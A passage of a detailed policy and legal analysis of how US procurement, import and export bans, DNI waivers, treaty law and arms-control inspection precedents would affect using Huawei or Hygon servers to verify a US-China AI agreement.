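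A Huawei or Hygon server is therefore very unlikely to become part of a national security system under ordinary procedures, even on loan. An intelligence agency could still check Chinese attestations if it kept the Chinese machine outside the system and treated its reports as untrusted data. A civilian agency could receive the reports first and pass copies to the intelligence agency through a one-way link. Whether the civilian agency's computer would then count as a national security system depends on how closely it worked with the intelligence agency, which can't be known until someone designs the regime.

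### The four arrangements compared

The table shows whether each rule restricts each arrangement as of December 2026, unless an entry gives a later date. "Obtain" refers to Part A of Section 889 and to Section 5949, "use" to Part B and General Prohibition 10, "import" to the FCC's rules, "deal in" to the ICTS rules, and "export" to the export regulations. The entries on contracts in arrangement 3 also reflect Part B.

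| Arrangement and vendor | Obtain | Use | Import | Deal in | Export |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agency buys, Huawei | Arguable for a server; clearly barred with Huawei switches | Presumed violation for named Ascend chips (clear) | No, if for exclusive government use (clear) | No ban now; Commerce could block the reseller (clear) | Not by buying (clear) |
| 1. Agency buys, Hygon | Not under Section 889 without a finding (clear); Section 5949 from December 2027 (open) | Open for accelerators | No (clear) | Same as Huawei | Not by buying (clear) |
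| 2. Agency borrows, Huawei | Arguable, both on the loan and on the server | Same as buying | Arguable if Chinese staff share the machine | No ban now; Commerce could block a private lender (clear) | Returning it to Huawei needs a licence (clear) |
| 2. Agency borrows, Hygon | Not under Section 889 without a finding (clear); Section 5949 from December 2027 (open) | Open for accelerators | No, with ordinary authorization (clear) | Same as Huawei | Returning it to Hygon needs a licence (clear) |
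| 3. Agency checks signatures, Huawei | Probably not without a contract (arguable); barred with one if the operator uses Huawei switches (clear) | Probably not (arguable) | No (clear) | Probably not for an agency (arguable) | Only if the US side sends controlled items (clear) |
| 3. Agency checks signatures, Hygon | Very probably not without a contract (arguable); with one, same as Huawei | Open for accelerators | No (clear) | Same as Huawei | Same as Huawei |
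| 4. Contractor hosts, Huawei | No, because the agency gets nothing (clear) | Arguable under Part B, with all federal business at risk | Probably barred for many servers (arguable) | No ban now, but Commerce can review it (clear) | Licence for unpublished technical help (clear) |
| 4. Contractor hosts, Hygon | No (clear) | Not under Part B without a finding or Huawei parts (clear); open for accelerators | No, with ordinary authorization (clear) | Same as Huawei | Same as Huawei |

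## Waivers available under existing law

Several of the bans on these arrangements can be waived, so a project might become lawful without a vote in Congress. For a Huawei server, the most important official is the Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who oversees the US intelligence agencies. Only the DNI can now waive Section 889, and the DNI could probably waive Section 5949 at the same time. But no published waiver covers anything like a verification regime.

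### The agency heads' power under Section 889 has lapsed

Subsection (d) of Section 889, which Wifcon reproduces, originally gave every agency head a waiver power as well. An agency head could use it once for each entity that asked, and the entity had to provide three things:

- a compelling justification for needing more time to comply;
- a full account of the covered equipment in its supply chain;
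- a plan for phasing that equipment out.

The agency head then had 30 days to send the account and the plan to congressional committees.

This power could last no more than two years after each ban began, so it expired no later than 13 August 2021 for Part A and 13 August 2022 for Part B. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *4.2104 Waivers* (2026) still includes the procedure with both dates, so readers could easily mistake it for a current option. It would not have suited verification anyway, because a company that asks for more time to comply has to intend to comply eventually, whereas agencies verifying an agreement would want to keep the equipment.

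### What the Director of National Intelligence can waive

Subsection (d) sets fewer conditions for the DNI, who may grant a waiver after determining that it "is in the national security interests of the United States". For these waivers, the statute requires no phase-out plan or notice to Congress and sets no maximum length. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Implementation of the Section 889(a)(1)(B) Prohibition* (2020) told contracting staff that the DNI's waiver power does not expire and is separate from the agency heads' power.

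The DNI can apparently waive Part A as well as Part B, and an agency that wants to buy a server needs the Part A waiver. The statute refers only to "a waiver", without naming either part, and practice supports reading it to cover both. GAO's *Telecommunications* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the Justice Department has waivers from the DNI's office to buy covered equipment, including mobile phones, for work in countries where no other devices are compatible with the local networks. The department has a memorandum with the DNI's office on controlling the phones' risks. It forbids agents to connect the phones to its networks and tells them to avoid discussing sensitive operations on them.

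A DNI waiver covers particular equipment used under a particular contract, and while it lasts, that use does not stop other agencies from hiring the contractor. Judge Silfen (2025) ruled on this in *The QED Group LLC v. The United States*, a case about Q2 Impact, which was working in Egypt for USAID, then the main US foreign aid agency. No Egyptian telecommunications provider complied with Section 889, so USAID applied its DNI waiver to the contract. The General Services Administration, which runs large government-wide purchasing programmes, then disqualified Q2 Impact from one of them because the company used covered equipment. The judge ruled that the disqualification was a mistake.

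This could help an American cloud company that hosts a Huawei rack for Chinese inspectors and also works for the Department of Veterans Affairs. If the Energy Department hired the company to host the rack and the DNI waived the ban for that contract, on Silfen's reading Veterans Affairs would not need its own waiver. The company would have less protection if it hosted the rack outside any federal contract, because Silfen read the waiver as not covering a contractor's private business. In that case, the DNI would have to write a waiver that expressly covered the hosting.

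A cautious company would still want something in writing from its other customers. Silfen noted that an agency can use its call for bids to exclude companies that rely on a waiver. Other judges on her court do not have to follow her ruling, and GAO, which also hears bid disputes, had decided against Q2 Impact in November 2024.

### The 2020 Defense Department waiver

The best-documented use of the DNI's waiver power began on 12 August 2020, the day before Part B took effect. Ellen Lord, the Defense Department's head of acquisition, had warned Congress that one camera in the parking lot of a supplier six or seven levels down the supply chain could disqualify a major contractor. She asked the DNI, John Ratcliffe, for a waiver.

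Ratcliffe gave her seven weeks, until 30 September. Defense News obtained his memo and reported on it in *Pentagon wins brief waiver from government's Huawei ban* (2020). He reasoned that the department's duty to provide forces that deter war is critical to national security, so buying goods and services for that purpose is in the national security interest. This argument could justify nearly any purchase the department makes.

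But the waiver Ratcliffe granted was limited. *The Latest Developments Under Section 889 Part B* (2020), by the law firm Miller & Chevalier, quotes his memo, which based the waiver on a "preliminary review". The waiver applied only to Part B, so the department could contract with companies that used Huawei equipment but could not buy the equipment itself. Before considering a longer waiver, Ratcliffe wanted evidence that the department understood the risks, specific measures to reduce them, and a plan for finding alternatives.

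Lord told reporters that the waiver covered low-risk items such as food, clothing, maintenance services and non-electronic construction materials. It did not cover major weapons systems or support for them, according to Defense One's *Pentagon Extends Deadline for Contractors' Ban on Chinese Equipment* (2020). One of its purposes was to let the department finish its end-of-year purchases before the funds expired.

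On 29 September 2020 the DNI granted a second waiver, which listed the permitted purchases by government product classification code. A department spokeswoman told Inside Defense that its scope was the same as before. The waiver expired on 30 September 2022, as Mayer Brown's *Expired* (2022) reported, and the department does not appear to have received another.

USAID's waiver has lasted longer. It first covered internet and phone services until September 2022, though USAID (2020) urged its partners to phase out covered technology. In 2021 the agency announced a modified waiver, running until 2028, for places with no compliant provider. USAID estimated that nearly 70% of its missions relied on providers with prohibited technology, according to InterAction, an alliance of aid organisations. Humentum's *Section 889 Update* (2022) reports that USAID also let organisations spend grant money on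 covered equipment until 30 September 2028, only where no other source existed.

Other waivers may exist. Smith, of the aid-sector association Humentum, reported that the State Department was asking for a six-year extension of its own, but the outcome is unclear. In 2025 government lawyers told Silfen's court that they knew of the USAID waiver, the expired Defense Department waiver and "possibly" one for State. They did not mention the Justice Department's waiver, either because it came later or because they had not heard of it. A project looking for precedents should therefore ask the DNI's office directly.

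### Waivers under the other purchasing bans

Section 5949, the ban on chips from SMIC, CXMT and YMTC that begins in December 2027, has more generous waivers. *FAR Council Proposes Rule to Ban Purchases of Certain Semiconductor Products* describes two kinds. Any agency head could waive the ban for up to two years at a time and renew the waiver. The agency head would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce about whether compliant products are available, and the Secretary of Defense or the DNI about national security. The DNI and the Secretaries of Defense, Commerce, Homeland Security and Energy can also each grant waivers independently. The statute requires them to find that a waiver serves critical national security interests, a somewhat stricter test than Section 889's. It also requires a report to Congress within 30 days.

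An agency head would have to argue that only Chinese attestations would suffice, as with the one-year exception for products without an alternative source. The five officials do not need to make that argument. An Energy Department project would have a particular advantage because the Secretary of Energy is one of the five.

FASCSA orders, which exclude a named supplier or product, have the most flexible waivers. Under the regulation, which SamSearch reproduces, an agency writes to the official who issued the order, identifies the product, gives a compelling justification and describes how it will reduce the risk. It can ask for a waiver for the whole agency, a class of purchases, a limited period or some other activity. The regulation sets no maximum length for a waiver. The contracting officer may not award the contract until the written approval arrives.

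Under the regulation, national-interest reasons for a waiver include "national security agreements". This phrase probably refers to agreements that companies sign with the government when a foreign investment raises security concerns, not to a treaty on AI. A project can still cite an AI treaty as a national-interest reason, because these agreements are only an example.

The nuclear-mission ban in Section 1656 is much less flexible. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *204.2104 Waivers*, the Secretary of Defense may waive it case by case for a single one-year period. The Secretary must find that the waiver is in the national security interest and certify to the congressional defense committees that the department can still guarantee its missions and is removing the equipment. This waiver could not cover a regime that needed Huawei telecommunications equipment in a nuclear command system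 for five years. The department has since moved the ban to a new part of its rulebook, according to Tenaglia (2026).

The Secretary of Defense can also waive Section 805, which bars the Defense Department from contracting with companies on the 1260H list. This waiver appears to resemble the lapsed one in Section 889, where a company asks for more time and offers a phase-out plan. If so, it would suit a verification regime badly. The simplest solution is for a civilian agency to buy the servers, since Section 805 does not apply to civilian agencies.

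The table sets out the other powers.

| Ban | Who can waive it | What they must find | Longest period | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 889 | Agency heads (lapsed) | Compelling need for more time, with a phase-out plan | To 13 August 2021 (Part A) or 2022 (Part B) | Congress; for Part B, also the DNI's office beforehand |
| Section 889 | DNI | National security interest | No limit | Nobody, under the statute |
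| Section 5949 | Any agency head | No compliant product, and no harm to critical security interests | Two years, renewable | Congress |
| Section 5949 | DNI; Secretaries of Defense, Commerce, Homeland Security and Energy | Critical national security interest | No stated limit | Congress |
| FASCSA order | The official who issued it | Compelling justification | No stated limit | Nobody, under the regulation |
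| Section 1656 | Secretary of Defense | National security interest, with removal under way | One year, once | Congressional defense committees |

### Permissions from Commerce and the FCC

A waiver of a purchasing ban does not change the export rules, so the project would need separate permission from Commerce. Anyone sending Huawei an unpublished test program or bug report would usually have to apply for a licence, because the exception for government exports (GOV) does not appear to cover a listed company. Commerce reviews applications with the Defense, State and Energy Departments, and generally presumes it will refuse those involving Huawei. A DNI waiver would support the application by showing that a senior security official had already judged the project worthwhile. Export licences normally last four years, so a longer project would normally need at least one renewal.

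Commerce might also have to authorize the purchase itself under General Prohibition 10, if project staff knew that the processors had been involved in an export violation. A DNI waiver also does not stop Commerce from blocking the seller under the ICTS rules, so the agency should resolve that issue with the Secretary of Commerce beforehand, preferably in writing.

FCC rules are easier to satisfy if a federal agency is the buyer, because they exempt equipment for exclusive government use. The DNI's waiver would not help a private company import covered Huawei servers, and conditional approval is not available for Huawei's entry on the Covered List.

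Conditional approval could matter for Hygon if the FCC ever added foreign-made servers as a category. Hygon would then have to apply itself, because an American host could not promise for it to move production to the United States. The two sides should settle who will apply, and on what terms, before they choose the hardware.

### Can a waiver support lasting reliance?

Most of these powers are meant for cases where the government wants to stop using the equipment but can't yet. The FAR Council described the Section 5949 waivers as "a bridge to near-term compliance" and said that agencies should not use them to put off compliance indefinitely. Agencies verifying an AI agreement would want Huawei's servers because they are Huawei's, and would want them for as long as the agreement lasted.

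The argument that the DNI could still waive Section 889 starts from the statute's text. Congress put the waiver powers of agency heads and the DNI next to each other, but imposed a deadline and a phase-out plan only on agency heads. Silfen relied on this contrast when she rejected the government's claim that Section 889 has a general policy of phasing out covered equipment, noting that the DNI may require a phase-out but does not have to. Finding out whether China is keeping an agreement on dangerous AI is also much closer to the ordinary meaning of national security than buying food and clothing, which Ratcliffe's waiver covered. USAID's waiver, with its later modification, runs for about eight years in all.

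No known waiver, however, was meant for a project that wanted Huawei equipment in particular. Aid workers in Egypt could not choose another phone network, Justice Department agents needed phones that worked, and the Defense Department wanted to keep making low-risk purchases while its contractors got ready to comply. But negotiators would be choosing Huawei. A Director might also doubt that Congress meant a one-sentence waiver to support a permanent programme built on the company it had banned by name. The risk also differs, because the Justice Department can tell its agents not to trust the phones, but verification depends on trusting Huawei's root of trust, since the attestations are worthless otherwise.

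The first argument is legally stronger. The statutory test is whether the waiver is in the national security interest, not whether the equipment is the only kind available, and courts rarely second-guess such a finding. It is also fair to respond that if China will accept only its own processors, there are no alternatives for this purpose. The second argument is a good prediction of what a Director would worry about. A project could address some of those concerns by relying on a Huawei attestation only when other evidence supports it, and by keeping valuable models off the machines.

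Even a well-drafted waiver would be a weak basis for an agreement with another state, because nothing in Section 889 stops a new Director from withdrawing it, and China would have no say. A fixed term would at least give both governments a date by which the waiver must be renewed or the hardware replaced.

### Fifty Huawei servers for five years

Suppose an Energy Department laboratory wants to place 50 Huawei servers in one of its buildings from March 2028 to March 2033. The servers use Kunpeng processors made by SMIC, with no Ascend cards or Huawei switches. The laboratory buys the servers from an American reseller that uses no Huawei equipment itself, and laboratory staff run them. Chinese inspectors may visit and read the results. The laboratory will report any flaws it finds to Huawei.

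The permissions would come in roughly this order:

1. **A legal decision inside the department.** Its lawyers decide whether to treat the servers as telecommunications equipment. The arguments are about even today, but the FAR Council's proposed definition would cover them. The safest course is to request a waiver "to the extent that Section 889 applies", which does not concede the point. The lawyers also check for FASCSA orders, including unpublished ones.
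2. **A security plan.** The official who will later authorize the system agrees in principle to the safeguards. The DNI will probably ask for this plan, as Ratcliffe did in 2020, and the Justice Department's memorandum on phones is a reasonable model.
3. **The DNI's waiver of Section 889.** It should name the server models and the building, and last until March 2033. It should cover Part B as well as Part A, in case the reseller's support work counts as using the servers. It should also cover spare parts, firmware updates and any replacement servers.
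4. **A waiver of Section 5949.** The Secretary of Energy can grant this independently. The DNI also holds this power, so a single decision could deal with both laws. If the project used the ordinary agency-head waiver, it would need two renewals to keep buying parts and support for five years.
5. **Commerce's permissions.** The laboratory needs authorization under General Prohibition 10 if the processors involved an export violation, a licence for what it will send to Huawei, and an assurance that Commerce will not block the reseller. It should have all of these before it signs the contract, because buying the servers could itself breach the prohibition.
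6. **The purchase.** The contracting officer records that no eligible country makes a suitable product, as the Trade Agreements Act requires for a larger purchase from China. The reseller discloses the Huawei equipment and the SMIC chips, and the officer awards the contract.
7. **Import.** The reseller brings the servers in for the government's exclusive use, so the laboratory doesn't need an FCC authorization. It should not let the inspectors operate the machines, because the use might then no longer be exclusive.
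8. **Authorization to operate.** After the laboratory has inspected the servers, the senior official accepts the remaining risk in writing. Until then the machines stay switched off.

The laboratory could avoid the fourth step by taking delivery before 23 December 2027, though it could not ordinarily add more servers later.

The security plan also has to account for the government's own network defenses. GAO reported that five of the six departments it examined use technology to detect covered devices when someone tries to connect them to a network. The Treasury requires its bureaus to isolate unauthorized devices automatically, and the Defense Department checks for covered equipment every month. Such controls might soon disconnect fifty Huawei servers from an ordinary agency network, so the laboratory should keep them on a separate one.

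The DNI's Section 889 waiver would be the hardest permission to get. Only the Director can sign it, and doing so would require finding that buying servers from Huawei is in the national security interest, while leading agencies that treat the company as an espionage threat. A president who had just signed an agreement with China could press the Director to do it, but without that pressure the Director seems unlikely to volunteer. The authorization to operate is also a serious obstacle because few officials will want to sign for Huawei hardware, but the Secretary of Energy can assign the decision to someone senior enough to accept the risk. Commerce's presumption of refusal is a policy, and the government has approved a great deal of trade with Huawei despite it.

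The same project would be considerably easier with Hygon servers. The laboratory could buy them from the same reseller without a Section 889 waiver, as long as the Secretary of Defense has made no finding against Hygon and the servers contain no Huawei parts. If SMIC made the processors, the Secretary of Energy could waive Section 5949. The project would still need Commerce's permissions and the authorization to operate, but it would not depend on the DNI.

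## What a treaty or a new statute would have to say

The Director of National Intelligence could waive Section 889 for fifty Huawei servers, but the next Director could cancel the waiver, so negotiators would want something more durable. The agreement with China could in theory lift the bans by itself, if the Senate approved it as a treaty and its wording were strong enough. In practice, the regime would also need an act of Congress, because a treaty can't appropriate money or rewrite contracts that companies have already signed.

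### When a treaty overrides a statute

The Constitution makes both treaties and federal statutes the supreme law of the land but does not rank them, so when the two conflict, courts apply the later one. The leading case is *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888), in which importers claimed that a treaty entitled them to bring in sugar from the Dominican Republic duty-free. The U.S. Supreme Court applied a later statute that imposed the duty, holding that "the one last in date will control the other", provided that the treaty is self-executing, meaning that it takes effect as domestic law without further legislation.

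Under the same rule, a treaty may supersede an earlier act of Congress, as the Court said in a statement quoted in Chest of Books' *Whether The Treaty Making Power May Modify Or Repeal*, an extract from an old legal treatise. Congress passed Section 889 in 2018 and Section 5949 in 2022, so a new AI treaty would be later than both. But examples are rare. In the best known, *Cook v. United States* (1933), a treaty with Britain overrode an earlier statute by reducing how far from shore the Coast Guard could seize British ships smuggling alcohol.

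Self-execution is the harder condition to meet. Before *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the International Court of Justice ruled that American courts must reconsider the cases of Mexican prisoners whom police had not told of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. In *Medellín*, the Supreme Court held that they did not have to, because a treaty promise to "undertake to comply" commits a government to act later without immediately binding judges. Justia's *Treaties as Law of the Land* explains that the president could not make the ruling binding on state courts without authorization from Congress.

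If an AI treaty provided that each side "undertakes to permit" the other's processors, an American court would probably treat it the same way, and Section 889 would still apply. Negotiators could instead write that agencies may buy and operate the listed equipment despite any other law, and the Senate could declare that it understands this provision to be self-executing. That might work for an agency's own purchase, but the agency would still need money from Congress. The Section 889 clause would also still bind any cloud company that had signed it.

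Under the date rule, a later ban on Chinese processors in one of the yearly defense acts would also override the treaty in US law, though the United States would still be breaking its promise to China. *The Dubious Constitutional Origins of Treaty Overrides* (2022) criticizes the rule partly for this reason, but notes that the Supreme Court has narrowed it to cases where Congress has clearly expressed an intention to override. A general purchasing ban that didn't mention the treaty might therefore not override it.

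According to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, judges also interpret statutes in harmony with earlier treaties whenever they can, following the 1804 *Charming Betsy* case. A treaty might therefore help with an unclear phrase. If a judge thought that "telecommunications equipment" could fairly include or exclude a bare Huawei processor, the treaty would be a reason to exclude it. The same reasoning could not justify a purchase of Huawei network switches, which are clearly telecommunications equipment.

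A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. The Senate approved New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty with Russia, by 71 to 26 after more than 20 hearings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). An ordinary bill needs a majority in each house, although ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes. Congress could approve the agreement and lift the bans in a single bill, much as it approved the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on missile launchers through a joint resolution. This seems the better route for verification hardware, because the House would have to vote on the exemption and the funding anyway.

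### What the president could promise alone

The president can also sign an executive agreement without asking Congress. Such an agreement could overcome many of the obstacles in the Commerce Department's rules, because the president can promise licences and approvals and then have officials grant them.

Sections 889 and 5949 are different because Congress wrote the bans itself. In 1953 a federal appeals court refused to enforce an executive agreement with Canada about potatoes because the president had bypassed Congress's procedure for limiting farm imports. The Supreme Court upheld the result on other grounds. An older arms-control statute may also block an executive agreement, since it generally requires a treaty or further legislation before the executive commits the country to militarily significant limits on its armaments. It is unclear whether an AI model counts as an armament.

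The president's best reply would rely on constitutional powers that Congress cannot take away. The president conducts diplomacy and commands the armed forces, and checking whether China is keeping an arms agreement involves both. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court let a president disregard a statute that gave Americans born in Jerusalem the right to have "Israel" recorded as their birthplace on their passports. The Court ruled that the statute interfered with the president's exclusive power to recognize foreign states.

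But the Court confined its ruling to recognition and declined to endorse a general presidential power over foreign relations. *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is a bigger problem for the president. During the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Court ordered him to give them back. Justice Robert Jackson explained in a concurring opinion that a president who acts against the will of Congress has only the powers that the Constitution gives the president, minus any that it gives Congress. Buying a server from a Chinese company involves both federal spending and foreign commerce, and the Constitution gives Congress power over each.

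A 2011 dispute shows roughly how far the president's power over diplomacy limits Congress's control of spending. Congress had barred the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from spending money on bilateral work with China, and its director met Chinese officials anyway. The Justice Department advised that the ban was unconstitutional when it stopped the president's chosen representatives from conducting diplomacy. GAO found that the office had broken the law on spending. Even the Justice Department's view, which covered diplomatic meetings, would not easily extend to buying servers.

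The constitutional argument is therefore strongest when an American official merely receives attestations from machines in China. If a court decided that those attestations were a forbidden "service", the president could argue with some force that Congress may not stop a diplomat from accepting evidence that another state offers. But that arrangement is probably lawful already, and the project most needs the argument for purchases, where it is weakest.

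A president who went ahead anyway might not be sued, since few people could show that a purchase by a government laboratory had harmed them. Contractors would face more risk, because a later administration could bring a False Claims Act case over a company's statement that it used no covered equipment. The company would then have to defend the president's legal theory in court.

### What earlier inspection treaties allowed

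Arms-control inspectors have relied on foreign equipment before. New START, which expired in February 2026, is the most detailed example.

Under the treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, inspectors could bring simple items such as measuring tapes, seals and pocket calculators. The host examined them and could impound anything it thought could perform functions unconnected with inspections. A general-purpose processor would fail that test because it is designed to run any program.

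The annex also made inspectors rely on devices that the host supplied. An American inspector confirming the position of a Russian missile silo had to use a Russian-supplied satellite receiver and whichever navigation system Russia chose. To check the receiver beforehand, the two sides took it to two agreed reference points, one chosen by each side. Its reading had to match the known coordinates to within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude (12 seconds of latitude is about 370 metres). The inspectors then sealed the receiver in a case until they reached the silo.

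This is a useful example for Chinese processors, since inspectors could give a Huawei server test programs with known answers before trusting it with a real one. But a rigged processor could detect a test and run correctly until the inspectors left. Satellites can also independently check a silo's location, whereas nobody outside the room may know what score an AI model should get.

Radiation detectors received closer scrutiny. The inspected side used them to show that an object on a missile was not a nuclear warhead. Before the first use, the side supplying the detector gave the other side one unit of each model to buy or examine, and the other side had 30 days to accept or reject it. Examiners could partly disassemble later units without damaging them. The test itself was simple. If the average background count was B, the object passed when its own average count was no more than

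B + 4√B.

With a background of 100 counts, the limit was 140. The host could ask for the calculation to be done by hand, which nobody could do for a safety test on a large AI model.

The treaty's joint commission, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, later tightened and extended these rules in a published series of decisions that starts with *Agreement Number 1* (2012). A 2017 agreement required either side's detectors to leave the host country if they turned out to measure any radiation other than neutrons. Repairs also had to take place outside the host country, so that neither side could alter a detector while claiming to repair it. The closest parallel to buying a Chinese server is a 2012 agreement that let each side buy the machines the other used to play back recordings of missile flight tests, with software and spare parts. The Russian machine came from an engineering centre in St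 Petersburg, and the American one from a firm in Maryland.

So the United States has accepted, in principle, that it might buy a rival's data equipment for verification. But the playback machine only had to read a recording, and Congress had not banned its maker. The 1991 START treaty allowed more complex devices. Its list of equipment for monitoring missile factories, in the U.S. Department of State's *Annex 9 to the Inspection Protocol*, includes personal computers, disk drives and data authentication devices. That is a better precedent for installing foreign computers at a sensitive site, although those computers were used to monitor what left a factory and did not hold its designs.

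#### Chemical weapons

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, an international body called the Technical Secretariat owns or holds the inspection equipment, calibrates it and protects it against unauthorized changes. Member states approve the list of equipment. A host country may check at the border that each item matches its description and carries the Secretariat's authentication, and may exclude any item that does not. It may not otherwise stop inspectors from bringing approved equipment to the site.

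The annex also exempts approved equipment from customs duties. Inspectors' personal articles are duty-free only if no law prohibits their import, but the annex puts no such limit on approved equipment. This suggests the drafters did not want a domestic import ban to keep out an approved instrument. A similar clause would help a Chinese inspection team with the FCC's rules. An international custodian would help less with the processor's root of trust, because Huawei would still have designed the chip and might still control its keys.

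Congress passed the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* about 18 months after the United States joined the convention. Its inspection provisions don't cover the inspectors' own equipment, so they offer no wording to copy for Huawei. The act is more useful as a guide to what Congress wants in return for admitting foreign inspectors. An FBI agent accompanies every inspection team, and no sample may leave the country for analysis. The president may also refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, which is a large exception. If Congress put the same clause in an AI statute, China would probably want one too.

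The Act also deals with stolen trade secrets. A company can sue the United States if an inspector's actions cost it proprietary information. Once the company shows a plausible case, the government must disprove it. Foreign persons responsible for the loss face sanctions for at least ten years. An AI developer asked to load its best model onto a Huawei server would surely want similar protections, although compensation would not fully make up for a leaked model.

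#### Nuclear inspections

The Additional Protocol gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider access to nuclear sites. The United States signed its version in June 1998, and Congress passed the implementing law in December 2006. The protocol took effect in January 2009, more than ten years after the signing. A similar delay might be too long for an AI agreement that needed new legislation.

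The law, in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, focuses on sites and information more than on instruments. US officials must accompany IAEA inspectors at all times. The president must have experts assess the sites' vulnerability to spying at least every five years. The president must also send Congress a list of sites 60 days before declaring them to the IAEA, with a certificate that every agency with a security interest has examined each one. A representative of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, attends visits to its licensees to protect secret and proprietary information.

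These safeguards would transfer well to sites with Chinese processors. But the precedent is weaker because the United States chose which sites to open. A DoD instruction denies the IAEA access to any site of "direct national security significance". This exclusion works because the United States is allowed nuclear weapons and the protocol does not try to verify how many it has. An AI agreement would presumably limit the most advanced models, so excluding the most sensitive data centres would prevent China from checking most of what it wanted to check.

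### What the exemption would have to cover

None of these laws had to set aside a ban on the equipment's manufacturer. A drafter would have to write that part from scratch. The main sentence could be quite short:

> Notwithstanding sections 889 and 5949, an executive agency may buy, borrow, host and operate listed verification equipment at a listed site, solely to verify the Agreement.

The most important word is "listed." An annex could list the model, serial number, firmware version and site of each machine, and the Secretary of Energy could update it after notifying Congress. As with the DNI's waiver, the definition of equipment should include spare parts, firmware updates and replacement machines. The other rules need their own provisions.

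| Rule | What the exemption should do |
|---|---|
| Section 889, Part A | Allow purchases, loans and services, including those paid for with federal grants |
| Section 889, Part B | Provide that hosting listed equipment, or running a model on it, is not "use" |
| Section 5949 | Exempt banned chips inside listed equipment, and American products that work with it |
| Section 805 | Exempt listed equipment only if the Defense Department takes part |
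| Section 1656 (nuclear and homeland defense missions) | Leave the ban in place |
| FASCSA orders and agency exclusions | Keep the officials' powers, but require them to consult the State Department first |
| FCC rules | Permit import and use at listed sites, even when Chinese inspectors operate the machine |
| ICTS rules | Treat listed equipment as approved, subject to the site's security conditions |
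| Export rules | Permit agreed test programs, flaw reports and repairs, and allow use despite General Prohibition 10 |

Under Part B, an exemption for agencies alone would not protect their contractors, so the statute should also cover the company that hosts the rack, the developer whose model runs on it and any subcontractor that maintains it. It should also state that a company may truthfully answer "no" when a contract form asks whether it uses covered equipment, if the listed machines are the only such equipment it has. The 1998 chemical weapons law is a modest precedent, because Congress amended general procurement law to stop agencies from making contractors waive constitutional rights related to inspections.

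The statute could require that listed machines be isolated, with no radio and no connection to any other agency or company network. Each would sit in a separate room, and staff would carry approved programs in and signed reports out. Congress should leave the technical details of the standard to the National Security Agency and NIST, since attackers will find new methods faster than Congress can amend a law. The agency would still need an authorization to operate, but the official signing it could point to a security standard that Congress had required.

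Inspection before use could follow New START, with sample machines for the other side to examine and a deadline for the answer. The deadline should be longer than 30 days, because a processor is far more complicated than a neutron detector. Congress should also require destructive tests on machines that the examiners choose at random. Suppose China delivers 50 servers and American engineers open five. If one server contains an altered chip, they have a 10% chance of choosing it. If ten do, the chance of choosing at least one is about 69%:

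1 − C(40,5)/C(50,5) ≈ 0.69.

Here C(n,5) is the number of ways to choose five servers from n. The calculation assumes that the engineers recognize any altered chip they examine. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest testing about one device in a thousand for large production runs. Testing at that rate would catch at least one of 1,000 compromised devices about 63% of the time, but the rate would be far too low for a fleet of 50.

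Congress would probably want a report at least 60 days before the first machine arrives, as with the nuclear sites, and an annual report afterwards. The chemical weapons law requires annual reports to cover suspected industrial espionage and the cost to companies. Annual reports under an AI law should also cover every firmware update and every machine that failed inspection, in classified form where necessary.

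The exemption should last for a fixed term, such as six years, but end earlier if either country withdraws from the agreement. It should also allow a few months to shut down the machines, erase the models and destroy or return the hardware. Otherwise, a company might be in breach of Part B the day after a president announced a withdrawal.

### A narrow exemption or a general override

Congress could avoid the long table with one clause that lets the president carry out the agreement "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The clause would also cover rules the drafters had overlooked and existing bans in obscure appropriations acts. Courts usually give such clauses considerable force.

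Courts do not always take the phrase "notwithstanding any other provision of law" literally, and a contracting officer might not want to be the first to test a clause that uses it. Read literally, such a clause would also override laws the project should obey, such as information security rules and spending limits. Members of Congress who distrust Huawei would have good reason to ask what else the president might do with the clause.

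A list of named statutes is safer but could miss a restriction. For example, the FCC might add foreign-made servers to the Covered List the year after the exemption passed. A reasonable compromise would be to name the main statutes and also include any other law or order that restricts equipment because of its maker or country of origin. The exemption would then cover a new FCC category or a future ban on Hygon, but agencies would still have to follow the ordinary rules on security and spending. Congress could also say that later bans do not apply to listed equipment unless they mention the exemption. A later Congress could still repeal the exemption, but it would be less likely to override it by accident with a new general ban.

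Whichever wording it chose, Congress could not give one of its houses a veto over the president's additions to the list, because the Supreme Court held one-house vetoes unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Congress could instead require the president to wait 60 days before adding a machine, which would give lawmakers time to pass a law against the addition.

### The security case against an exemption

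Opponents would first object that a chip can contain a flaw that no test finds, and that its maker can later call the flaw an accident. Aarne and Petrie point out that commercial security chips face attackers less capable than states, and that one compromised device may be enough to steal a powerful model. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access to data centres can often substitute for verification technology that is not ready, so an opponent could reasonably ask for more inspectors and fewer Chinese chips.

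An exemption would have drawbacks besides the risk of hidden flaws. American engineers who reported a vulnerability to Huawei would be helping to secure processors that the Chinese military might also use. The exemption would also be awkward abroad, because the United States has spent years pressing its allies to remove Huawei from their phone networks. And people could cite an exemption for 50 machines to argue for exempting 5,000.

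Supporters would reply that Congress was worried about equipment that carries other people's data through large networks. A phone switch handles millions of calls and its maker can often access it remotely, whereas a verification server would run an agreed program in a sealed room. Congress accepted a version of this distinction in Section 889 by exempting equipment that cannot route traffic or read user data. Aarne and Petrie suggest that many worries about backdoors would ease if the country that designed the hardware lacked the access needed to exploit them.

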